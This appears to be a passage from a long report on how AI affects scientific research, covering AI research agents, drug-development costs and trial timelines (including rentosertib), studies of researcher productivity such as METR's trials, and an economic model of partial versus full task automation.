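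Researchers can easily check this kind of analysis by hiding some of the data during training and comparing the model's predictions with the recorded answers. The check works only for new data that resemble the old. It also can't confirm an explanation, since a model may predict well for the wrong reason. King points out that, as with AlphaFold 2, people still define the problem, select the data and decide what counts as success.

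Language-model agents can take over more of this work. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Its agents read the literature and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. They suggested drugs that might do this, and people tested those drugs on cells in a dish. Another agent analysed the measurements several times independently, to reduce the risk that one odd choice would decide the result.

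The first round pointed to a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin suggested measuring which genes the compound switched on, and the results revealed a possible mechanism. Robin then proposed more drugs. One of them, ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma, worked better than the first compound. Robin produced the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analysis, while people did the bench work.

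Google's Co-Scientist focuses on generating hypotheses. Its agents propose ideas, criticise them, compare them in pairs in a tournament, and revise the best. In *Towards an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tested some of its suggestions in the laboratory, including existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Several of the drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish, but experts had helped choose which suggestions to test, so the result does not show how good the full list was.

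In another test, researchers at Imperial College London asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between different species of bacteria. Within two days, its top hypothesis was that the DNA takes tails from various viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers had already found this through years of experiments but had not yet published it. However, New Scientist pointed out that the system had access to an earlier paper by the same group. That paper already described the DNA as stealing viral tails, so Co-Scientist had less left to work out than the comparison with years of experiments suggests.

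The tournament can only compare hypotheses by argument, so a persuasive but wrong one may win. The Imperial researchers knew immediately that the answer was right because they had already done the experiments. Someone would have to test a new hypothesis afterwards, and in medicine, experiments on cells in a dish are only the first test. Researchers would still have to show that ripasudil improves the sight of patients with macular degeneration.

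## Drug development as a test of the whole chain

Ripasudil already has a safety record because doctors use it for glaucoma, but a new drug has none and must pass a series of trials in people before anyone may sell it. Companies and regulators track how long these trials take, what they cost and how often drugs fail, so we can calculate how faster or better discovery would affect the whole chain.

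### From target to approval

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on it, then test the best candidate in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials then give the drug to a small group of people, mainly to check that it is safe. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether it helps patients, and Phase 3 repeats that test on a larger scale. Finally, a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, reviews the results.

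*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses trial contracts, FDA records and published studies to estimate the time, cost and chance of success at each stage. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives newer success rates, for 2014 to 2023.

| Stage | Months | Cost per drug ($ million) | Chance of passing | Chance of passing, 2014–2023 | What machines can do |
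|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical work | 31.2 | 11.8 | 68% | No figure | Choose targets, design molecules, run many of the cell tests |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 7.1 | 60% | 47% | Handle data |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 21.0 | 36% | 28% | Find suitable patients, handle data |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 89.3 | 66% | 55% | Find suitable patients, handle data |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 2.6 | 88% | 92% | Help prepare and read the documents |
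| Whole chain | 117.1 | 131.8 | 8.5% | 6.7%, from Phase 1 | |

The nonclinical cost is the least certain figure, because Sertkaya and colleagues derived it from a ratio in an earlier study. The newer success rates are based on a large sample. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* describes the same data and counts 10,954 programmes, each testing one drug for one disease.

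In the older figures, a drug entering Phase 1 had a 12.5% chance of approval, nearly twice the chance in the newer ones. Norstella attributes part of the fall to biomarkers, measurable signs of a drug's effect on the body, which let companies drop a failing drug before they pay for a large trial.

Trials have also slowed recently. The median time for clinical development reached 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that runs and analyses trials. By comparison, Sertkaya and colleagues' figures for trials and review add up to just over seven years.

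### Rentosertib

Rentosertib has gone further along this chain than any other drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it.

Insilico Medicine (2026), which developed the drug, says its software found the target by combining measurements from scarred tissue with maps of how proteins interact, scientific papers and patents. The software ranked an enzyme called TNIK first among the targets of its class. A second program designed molecules to block the enzyme. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the program generated molecules that could form hydrogen bonds with one amino acid in TNIK, and the final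 design also has a water-repelling part that fills a deep pocket in the enzyme.

*TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* reports that going from target to candidate took about 18 months, compared with the typical three to five years. Insilico Medicine says its programmes now take 12 to 18 months on average, and its chemists make and test only 60 to 200 molecules for each.

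The drug then passed a Phase 1 safety trial and entered a small Phase 2a trial at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about equally common in every group, although liver damage and diarrhoea made some patients stop treatment.

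The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. In the group taking 60 mg once a day, this rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), according to the medical news site AJMC. In the placebo group, it fell by 20.3 millilitres (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 millilitres, and a gain of about 80 is usually enough to matter to a patient. But each group had only about 18 people, and a rough calculation from the two intervals gives a range of about −10 to 250 millilitres for the difference, so chance could explain it.

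A larger trial has to settle the question. Insilico dosed the first Phase 3 patient in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) describes the company's plan, which takes four years.

| Step | Planned end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites | November 2028 | 26 |
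| Finish the last patient's year of treatment | November 2029 | 12 |
| Analyse the results | December 2029 | 1 |
| Apply for approval | March 2030 | 3 |
| Review by the regulator | September 2030 | 6 |

Insilico picked TNIK at the end of 2019, so the whole chain would take almost 11 years, compared with 12 to 14 with conventional discovery. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI speeds up the work until there is a drug candidate, but that after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

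### Faster discovery or fewer failures

If nonclinical work took no time at all, the chain would shrink from 117.1 months to 85.9 (9.8 years to 7.2) on Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, a reduction of 27%. This overstates the possible saving, because nonclinical work includes animal tests that no software can finish instantly. Other figures give a similar result. If discovery takes two and a half to four years, as Insilico Medicine puts it, and clinical development takes ten, removing discovery saves between 20% and 29%.

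Now suppose that discovery is no faster but that candidates fail half as often. Every approved drug has to pay for the ones that failed, so the cost of an approval is

cost = c₁/P₁ + c₂/P₂ + … + c₅/P₅

where cᵢ is the cost of putting one drug through stage i, and Pᵢ is the chance that a drug entering that stage is eventually approved. For Phase 2, P is 0.359 × 0.655 × 0.883, or 21%, so the $21 million trial programme costs $101 million per approval. All five stages together come to $454 million. (Sertkaya and colleagues' own total, $516 million, includes studies after approval.)

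| Change | Candidates that reach approval | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | $454 million | |
| Half as many failures in Phase 1 | 11.3% | $406 million | 11% |
| Half as many failures in Phase 2 | 16.1% | $314 million | 31% |
| Half as many failures at every stage | 35.6% | $207 million | 54% |
| No failures at all | 100% | $132 million | 71% |
| Nonclinical work costs nothing | 8.5% | $315 million | 31% |

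Halving the failures in Phase 2 alone would save as much as eliminating the cost of all nonclinical work. Halving them at every stage would cut the total cost by more than half, or by about two-thirds if the newer success rates are used.

Faster development also saves some money, because money spent years before approval could have earned a return elsewhere. Sertkaya and colleagues count this lost return at 11% a year, which raises their total to $879 million. If nonclinical work cost the same but took no time, the total would fall by about $48 million, or 5%.

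*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method, using companies' published accounts and the number of patients in their trials. For 38 drugs approved in 2019, the median direct cost was $150 million. This rose to $193 million with the cost of capital included, and to $708 million when the cost of abandoned drugs was added. The mean was $1.31 billion because a few drugs were very expensive.

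Instant discovery would bring every drug to patients 2.6 years sooner, but if companies kept starting the same number of trials, the number of approvals per year would eventually be the same as before. Halving the number of failures at every stage would let the same budget pay for 2.2 times as many approved drugs every year. Economic growth depends on the rate of new ideas, so this lasting increase is worth more to growth than a one-time speedup. Speed matters more where researchers need one drug's trial results before they can choose the next target.

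Even if developers could avoid every failed trial by working out in advance which drug candidates would succeed, they would still face a cost of $132 million and a wait of nearly ten years, as long as regulators required trials of the successful drug.

### How AI-discovered drugs have fared

The best-known analysis of AI-discovered molecules is by Boston Consulting Group. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 of them had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023 and 21 had succeeded (88%), compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. In Phase 2, about 40% of a smaller sample succeeded. ProMarket points out that this Phase 2 rate is roughly the industry's usual one, and that the consultants expected a positive but modest effect overall.

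Luck alone probably doesn't explain the Phase 1 result. With 21 successes in 24, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%, which is still above the historical range. The Phase 2 result is much weaker evidence. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports the same percentages from the data company PitchBook, which counted 10 completed trials by AI-focused companies. With four successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. PitchBook compared the 40% with a current industry average of 29% and saw an improvement, while other analysts compare it with an older average of about 40% and see none.

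A newer comparison avoids this problem by using similar companies over the same period. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies had a Phase 1 success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and there were too few Phase 3 results to analyse. IQVIA's researchers checked that each programme really used AI, which made the sample more trustworthy but small.

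The drugs in these samples may have been easier to develop. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived programmes use well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's breakdown supports this. The largest group used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target, and fewer used it to find the target. A fair test would therefore compare AI-designed drugs with conventional drugs whose targets are equally familiar. Rentosertib is not typical of the group because its target is new.

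Success in Phase 1 also depends on a company's decision to continue. A young company that needs to show investors a drug in Phase 2 might continue after a result that would make a large company stop. Companies also drop drugs for lack of money. Recursion, another AI drug company, shelved three drugs in 2025 while cutting costs after a merger, Fortune (2025) reported, though the company called the decision "data-driven". It is also debatable whether AI discovered some of these drugs, according to the chemist Peter Coveney, quoted in Scientific Computing World.

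If the Phase 1 advantage is real, it is close to the scenario in the second row of the table above, where halving Phase 1 failures raises the pass rate to 80% and saves 11%. The larger savings require better results in Phase 2, where most drugs fail and where AI has not yet shown a clear benefit. By October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

### Can trials be shortened?

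Much of the time in clinical development has little to do with biology. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The gaps between trials, while companies decide, raise money and prepare, typically add up to about 17 months, according to Drug Store News. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) finds that these gaps grew by another three months in 2025. Total development time was shorter in 2024, at 8.9 years. Human biology can't explain the increase since then, though changes in the mix of diseases under study might explain some of it.

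Rentosertib's plan shows how much time could be saved. Each of its 50 sites needs to recruit only one patient every four months, yet recruitment takes more than twice as long as the treatment. Suppose, using invented figures, that software searching medical records, along with more sites, cut recruitment from 26 months to six, and that application and review took three months instead of nine. The whole process would take 22 months instead of four years, and every patient would still be treated for a full year.

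To go below that, researchers would have to learn the answer sooner. A good biomarker could show within weeks whether a drug will help over several years. But to know that a change after 12 weeks predicts survival, researchers first have to follow patients until enough of them have died. They need to do that long study only once for a given marker and type of drug, and many later drugs can then benefit from it. A marker can still mislead when a new drug works in a different way.

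An adaptive trial changes while it is running, under rules fixed in advance. An adaptive trial of rentosertib could have dropped the weaker dosing schedules after 12 weeks and kept recruiting for the best one, moving from Phase 2 to Phase 3 without a gap. The statistical analysis has to account for the chance that the chosen schedule performed best only by luck. According to Applied Clinical Trials, regulators increasingly support such designs.

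*Integration of biological avatars and digital twins for “ex vivo clinical trials”* goes further, proposing to test drugs on patients' tissue in the laboratory and on computer models of individual patients, to weed out failures before human trials. It cites Alzheimer's disease, for which 229 of the 230 compounds with known outcomes in trials between 2002 and 2012 failed, most of them because they did not work or were too toxic. That record shows the need for better screening, but it is also a reason for caution, because companies had already tested those compounds in the laboratory and thought them promising enough to try in people. A simulation built on the same incomplete understanding of the disease would probably have passed many of them too.

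Regulators could also ask for less evidence. They have approved some drugs based on Phase 2 trials alone, which saves about 26 months. However, about a third of the drugs that enter Phase 3 fail there, despite promising Phase 2 results. If regulators skipped Phase 3 for every drug, patients would get the successful drugs two years earlier but would also take many that don't work.

Some waiting would remain under any rules. If a drug slows scarring over a year, a trial needs about a year to show the effect, unless it can measure an earlier marker instead. Detecting rare side effects takes large numbers of patients. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000, a trial that gave it to 320 people would have only a 27% chance of detecting at least one case, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 people. Even if machines did every research task in the larger trial, about 3,000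 people would still have to take the drug.

Biomedical tests are only partly informative, as Zitnik points out, so their results also provide less information than a checked proof. A failed Phase 2 trial may mean that the target was wrong, the dose was too low or the patients were too ill, and AI has to learn from such results to choose better targets.

The evidence suggests that trials could be much shorter than they are, but not as short as a computation. If trials and review took half as long and discovery were unchanged, the whole chain would be 37% shorter, a bigger gain than from instant discovery. If discovery were also instant, a new drug would still take more than three and a half years.

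## Field studies and surveys of researchers who use AI

If AI speeds up the search for a drug today, patients may not benefit for a decade. The effect on researchers should be visible much sooner, in how much they publish, how long their tasks take and how many of them are hired. If AI mainly replaces researchers' work, laboratories could get the same results with fewer people, but if it mainly complements their work, the same people should get more done until some other task holds them back.

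### Papers and citations

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. The model identified 310,957 such papers (0.75%), mostly from the decades before chatbots. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 years for the others.

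Scientists choose whether to use AI, however, and those who do may also have more money, better students or more ambition. Suppose future adopters publish two papers a year and everyone else publishes one. If AI raises the adopters' output by 30%, to 2.6 papers, they will publish 2.6 times as much as the others. Hao and colleagues found that AI users' advantage persisted when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish its cause.

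Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by comparing the same authors before and after they adopted AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and measured how its word choice differed from that of the originals. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that resembled the rewrites.

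Authors who adopted AI then posted more papers than similar authors who had not, with gains of 36% in the archive that covers mathematics, physics and computer science, 53% in biology, and 60% in social science and law. The gain was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions (43% to 89%) and smaller for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries (24% to 46%). Much of the benefit therefore probably came from help with writing in English, which speeds up publication but not the experiments.

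Even the before-and-after comparison has some bias. Authors count as adopters only once they post a paper, so adoption tends to coincide with a productive period. Someone who used a language model on a project that failed would not be counted.

The extra papers may also be worse on average. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication in a journal or at a conference for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. Editors can no longer treat polished writing as a rough sign of careful work, so they have to spend more time on the content.

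Hao and colleagues also tested whether AI changes what scientists study. They used a program that represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They measured the range of subjects in a sample of papers by the distance from the sample's centre to its farthest point. AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range than other papers by this measure, and the later papers that cited them were 22% less likely to cite one another. The most likely reason is that subjects with large data sets attract more AI research than subjects with little data.

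Kusumegi and colleagues, by contrast, found that scientists who adopted language models cited more books and slightly newer, less-cited papers. Both results can be true, because a language model can broaden what a scientist reads while machine learning leads scientists towards the same problems. But if many of the extra papers overlap, counting papers will overstate the growth in new ideas.

### A disavowed experiment

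Assigning AI to researchers at random would remove most of the doubt about whether those who adopt it already differ from those who don't. In November 2024, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper that seemed to report such an experiment. It described a large American company that had given its materials scientists an AI design tool, choosing at random which teams received it first. The paper claimed that the tool led to many more new materials, patents and product prototypes, that the best scientists gained most because they could tell good suggestions from bad, and that most scientists enjoyed their work less.

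Prominent economists praised the paper and newspapers covered it. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the research itself, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Its figures are unreliable even as a rough guide, so forecasts that relied on them need another basis.

### Trials with software developers

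The best-known controlled trials have tested AI on software development, which is part of research in most fields. In METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

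That result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. It was also uncertain at the time, and *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates that if such trials vary as much as those in medicine and economics, a repeat with the same tools could find developers taking anywhere from 55% less time with AI to nearly three times as much. Three other field experiments, summarised in *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026), had already found a gain, especially among less experienced developers.

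| Trial | Participants | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | 19% more time per task (2% to 39% more) |
| Three field experiments | 4,867 professional developers | 26% more tasks completed |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 from the first trial | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |

METR (2026) considers its own late-2025 figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

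Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 9.6 hours each and the other two to one hour each, and the developer leaves those two out of the trial. The trial would measure a saving of 4%, but the saving across all ten tasks would be 21%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some sign of this even among the tasks that developers did submit. AI reduced the time taken by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks where the developers had expected a large saving.

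METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had eight hours of working time to make the same AI training program run faster. The pilot randomly assigned them to work with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because no group worked without AI, the pilot did not measure the full benefit of either model.

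AI can help people work faster but leave them with a weaker understanding of the result. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* also cites an experiment in which 69 students, researchers and developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, they completed more than twice as much of the task, but their median score on technical questions about the resulting code fell from 100% to 87.5%. A researcher who understands the code less well may take longer to find an error in it.

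### Why people overestimate the speedup

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. But respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times across three versions of the question.

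People can answer both questions honestly and still give different figures, because AI changes which tasks are worth doing. Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week on data analysis, and AI cuts the time for the same analysis to 32 hours. The researcher spends the other eight hours making interactive charts. These would have taken 80 hours by hand but are only as useful as 16 hours of ordinary analysis.

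| What we compare | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the original analysis | 40 hours | 32 hours | 1.25 times |
| Time for everything done that week | 120 hours | 40 hours | 3 times |
| Value of the week's work, in hours of ordinary analysis | 40 | 56 | 1.4 times |

The threefold speedup is real, but most of it comes from work that nobody would have done by hand. The last row matters most for economic growth. It can exceed the first row, as it does here, when AI makes useful new projects practical.

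People's estimates may also be wrong. In the early-2025 trial, the developers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points. In the survey, METR examined the finished work of two respondents who had claimed at least tenfold gains in value, and judged both claims exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to answer.

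In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists wrote a review of climate research with an AI system. All of them estimated that it made them at least twice as fast, and nearly a third put the speedup above tenfold. But they added most of the final report's content themselves, and none fully trusted the system. It seems to have given them a useful starting point without replacing their judgement.

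AI companies have published very different figures for how much AI helps their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day as before by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company has also reported that its Mythos model made employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI helps as much as having everyone do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

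Benzinga (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic thought AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR later assessed that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their former pace. The two claims are compatible because AI was not the only cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI, and AI would have made it a further 1.7 times as fast. METR's twofold estimate depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR adds that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

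### From faster coding to finished products

Even a correctly measured gain on one task need not increase an organisation's output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tested this with records of about 300 million work events at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared companies that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the early adopters might have grown faster anyway, but it covers the whole process from writing code to releasing it.

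Chen and Stratton found that engineers wrote 30% more lines of code after their companies adopted AI agents. The number of finished tasks and projects rose only slightly. That increase could have been due to chance, and they can rule out a rise of more than 12%. The main obstacle was code review, in which colleagues check a change before the company uses it. Reviews took longer, contained more comments and more often led to revisions.

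This is direct evidence of a bottleneck, but it reveals little about how tight bottlenecks become when automation goes much further. If writing and reviewing code were two equally important tasks, a 30% increase in writing alone would raise output by 13% at σ = 1/2 and by 14% at σ = 1, a difference too small for a study like this to detect. Different values of σ lead to very different results only when one task becomes many times more productive than the other.

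AI might also relieve the bottleneck by helping to review papers. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports on trials at two computer science conferences, where Google's software commented on authors' papers. About 92% of the participants found the comments helpful. Among authors with theory papers, 35% found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These authors still had to judge which comments were right, but their fixes may have saved the reviewers some work.

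### Jobs and spending

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment after companies adopted AI agents. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, but their estimate for engineers is less precise and allows for a fall of up to 13.8%. So AI has not yet replaced software engineers on a large scale at these companies, though they could have missed a moderate decline.

The closest evidence on scientists' employment is the size of research teams. Hao and colleagues found that teams on AI papers had 5.6 members on average, compared with 6.9 on other papers. Junior scientists accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. This could mean that AI does some of the work that used to train beginners. But a project that analyses existing data needs fewer people in the lab whether or not it uses AI, and smaller teams need not mean fewer jobs if the number of projects grows.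 Because AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, the effect on overall scientific employment up to 2025 must have been small.

Spending on computing has grown much faster than any workforce could. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, more than tripling each year. Much of this capacity serves customers, so it is not a measure of research spending. Research wages would be a useful further test, because if people remain the bottleneck, companies should be paying more for those who can do the tasks that AI cannot.

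### Why national productivity would respond late

A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper published in February 2026 reports a survey of 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. About 90% of firms reported that AI had had no measurable effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. A quarter of the executives did not use AI at work, and those who did averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

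These figures are weak evidence against a research boom, because new ideas affect productivity only after people put them to use. Suppose that new ideas normally raise productivity by 1% a year and that AI suddenly doubles the output of all research. If a fifth of the results reach users after two years and the rest after 12, productivity growth would be only 0.2 percentage points higher from year two to year 12, and a full point higher after that. Ordinary fluctuations could easily hide the smaller increase.

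National statistics also value most research by what it costs, so a laboratory that makes twice as many discoveries on the same budget adds no more to measured output until someone uses the discoveries. Faster software development could appear in the statistics sooner, but the companies in Chen and Stratton's study had not released much more software. Strong productivity growth would not prove that research had sped up, since companies can also use AI to do routine work more cheaply.

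### Expert opinion

Direct evidence on growth is scarce, so forecasts rely partly on judgement. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked how likely it was that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research and development, and most of those who answered considered this at least about as likely as not. However, the respondents were experts on AI, not on clinical trials or factories, and the question assumed nearly full automation from the start. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, the median respondent expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, compared with twice as valuable in March 2026.

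On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and technology experts published a statement called "We Must Act Now". The signatories included 15 Nobel laureates, as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (BNN Bloomberg, *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact*, 2026). They think AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). They want governments and companies to prepare in advance because "we cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation" (Wilson, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*, 2026).

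The statement shows that many leading economists take a large transformation seriously. It doesn't show what share of the profession agrees, because people who disagreed had no reason to sign, and some who signed may support preparation while thinking explosive growth unlikely. Davidson and his three co-authors were among the initial signatories, and one of them, Anton Korinek, now works at the Anthropic Institute. The four describe explosive growth as a possibility that depends on measurable quantities, including the share of tasks that machines can do and how much the tasks still left to humans slow the rest.

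## A model of research tasks: partial against full automation

We can estimate how much the tasks left to people would slow research with a model that Jones built around his idea production function. Its inputs, for a given field, are the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Its output is how many times faster a laboratory with the same budget would make progress. "Machines" here includes microscopes, centrifuges and furnaces as well as AI.

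### When a laboratory switches to machines

In the model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. A laboratory gives a task to a machine when a dollar spent on the machine buys at least as much of the task as a dollar spent on a person:

(machine's output per hour / machine's cost per hour) ÷ (person's output per hour / person's wage) ≥ 1

A slow machine can pass this test. Suppose a technician costs $40 an hour and prepares 20 samples in that time, or $2 a sample. A robot that costs $10 an hour and prepares only eight would cost $1.25 a sample. Toropov's two-armed robot, though capable, would fail the test at about $5 an attempt.

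Automating the last part of a task may also cost more than it saves. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* studies this in image sorting and similar classification work.

For the simplest problem, with two classes, the 2026 paper estimates that a small AI system could replace 80.4% of the labour and a medium-sized one 91.1%. With 500 classes, extra training helped the medium-sized system much less than the small one. A company may therefore stop at partial automation because automating the remaining few per cent is not worth the expense.

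### How a fixed budget moves

Suppose that machines do all the design work in a laboratory, people do all the testing, and the two are equally important. The laboratory has $3 million a year. A unit of design costs $250,000 and a unit of testing costs $1 million. With σ at 1/2, research output is the harmonic mean of the quantities of design and testing. The laboratory gets the most output, 2.67, by buying four units of design and two of testing. Splitting the money equally would give only 2.4.

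| Change | Spent on design | Spent on testing | Units of design | Units of testing | Output | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00m | $2.00m | 4 | 2 | 2.67 | 1 |
| Design machines become 10 times as productive | $0.41m | $2.59m | 16.4 | 2.6 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Design becomes free | $0 | $3.00m | Unlimited | 3 | 6 | 2.25 |
| Machines take over testing at $250,000 a unit | $1.50m | $1.50m | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.25 |
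| Machines do both at $25,000 a unit | $1.50m | $1.50m | 60 | 60 | 60 | 22.5 |

When design gets cheaper, the laboratory moves money to testing, because testing now limits its output. Making design free multiplies output by 1.5 because design is no longer a constraint, and by another 1.5 because the whole budget can go to testing. Output is then 2.25 times its original level, and no improvement in design can raise it further, because the $3 million budget buys only three units of testing.

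Automating testing too gives the same gain of 2.25 without improving the machines. It also removes the ceiling, so machines ten times as productive then make research ten times as fast. The gain depends on the machines initially being four times cheaper than people. If they cost the same as people, automating every task would gain nothing.

Jones shows that a small percentage rise in machine productivity speeds up progress by that percentage times the machines' share of spending. A 1% rise speeds up progress by 0.33% at the start of the example, but by only 0.14% once design machines are ten times as productive, because they then account for 14% of spending. After full automation, machines account for all spending, so a 1% rise speeds up progress by 1%.

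### The formula

For any mixture of better machines and wider automation, the multiple in the rate of progress is

[m^−(1−σ) · s(1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

Here m is the rise in machine productivity, and ρ is the fraction of human tasks that stay human. At the start, γ is the machines' share of tasks and s is their share of spending.

The first term in the bracket measures how much the machine tasks hold research back. It starts at s, grows as machines take on more tasks, and shrinks as they get better at them. The fraction (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ is the number of tasks machines do now, divided by the number they did before. The second term measures how much the human tasks hold research back, and shrinks only when machines take some of them over. Before any change, m and ρ are both 1, so the bracket is s + (1 − s) = 1. The outer exponent is negative, so a smaller bracket means faster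 progress. At σ = 1/2 the exponent is −2, so halving the bracket makes progress four times as fast.

Jones's main example has s = 1/3, γ = 1/2 and σ = 1/2, the same values as in the laboratory example above. If machines become ten times as productive and take on half of the human tasks, the machine part is 0.316 × 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.158 and the human part is 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.333. Their sum, 0.491, gives a multiple of 4.1.

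| Rise in machine productivity | All human tasks stay human | Half stay | A tenth stay | None stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 4.1 | 14 | 22.5 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 6.8 | 59 | 225 |
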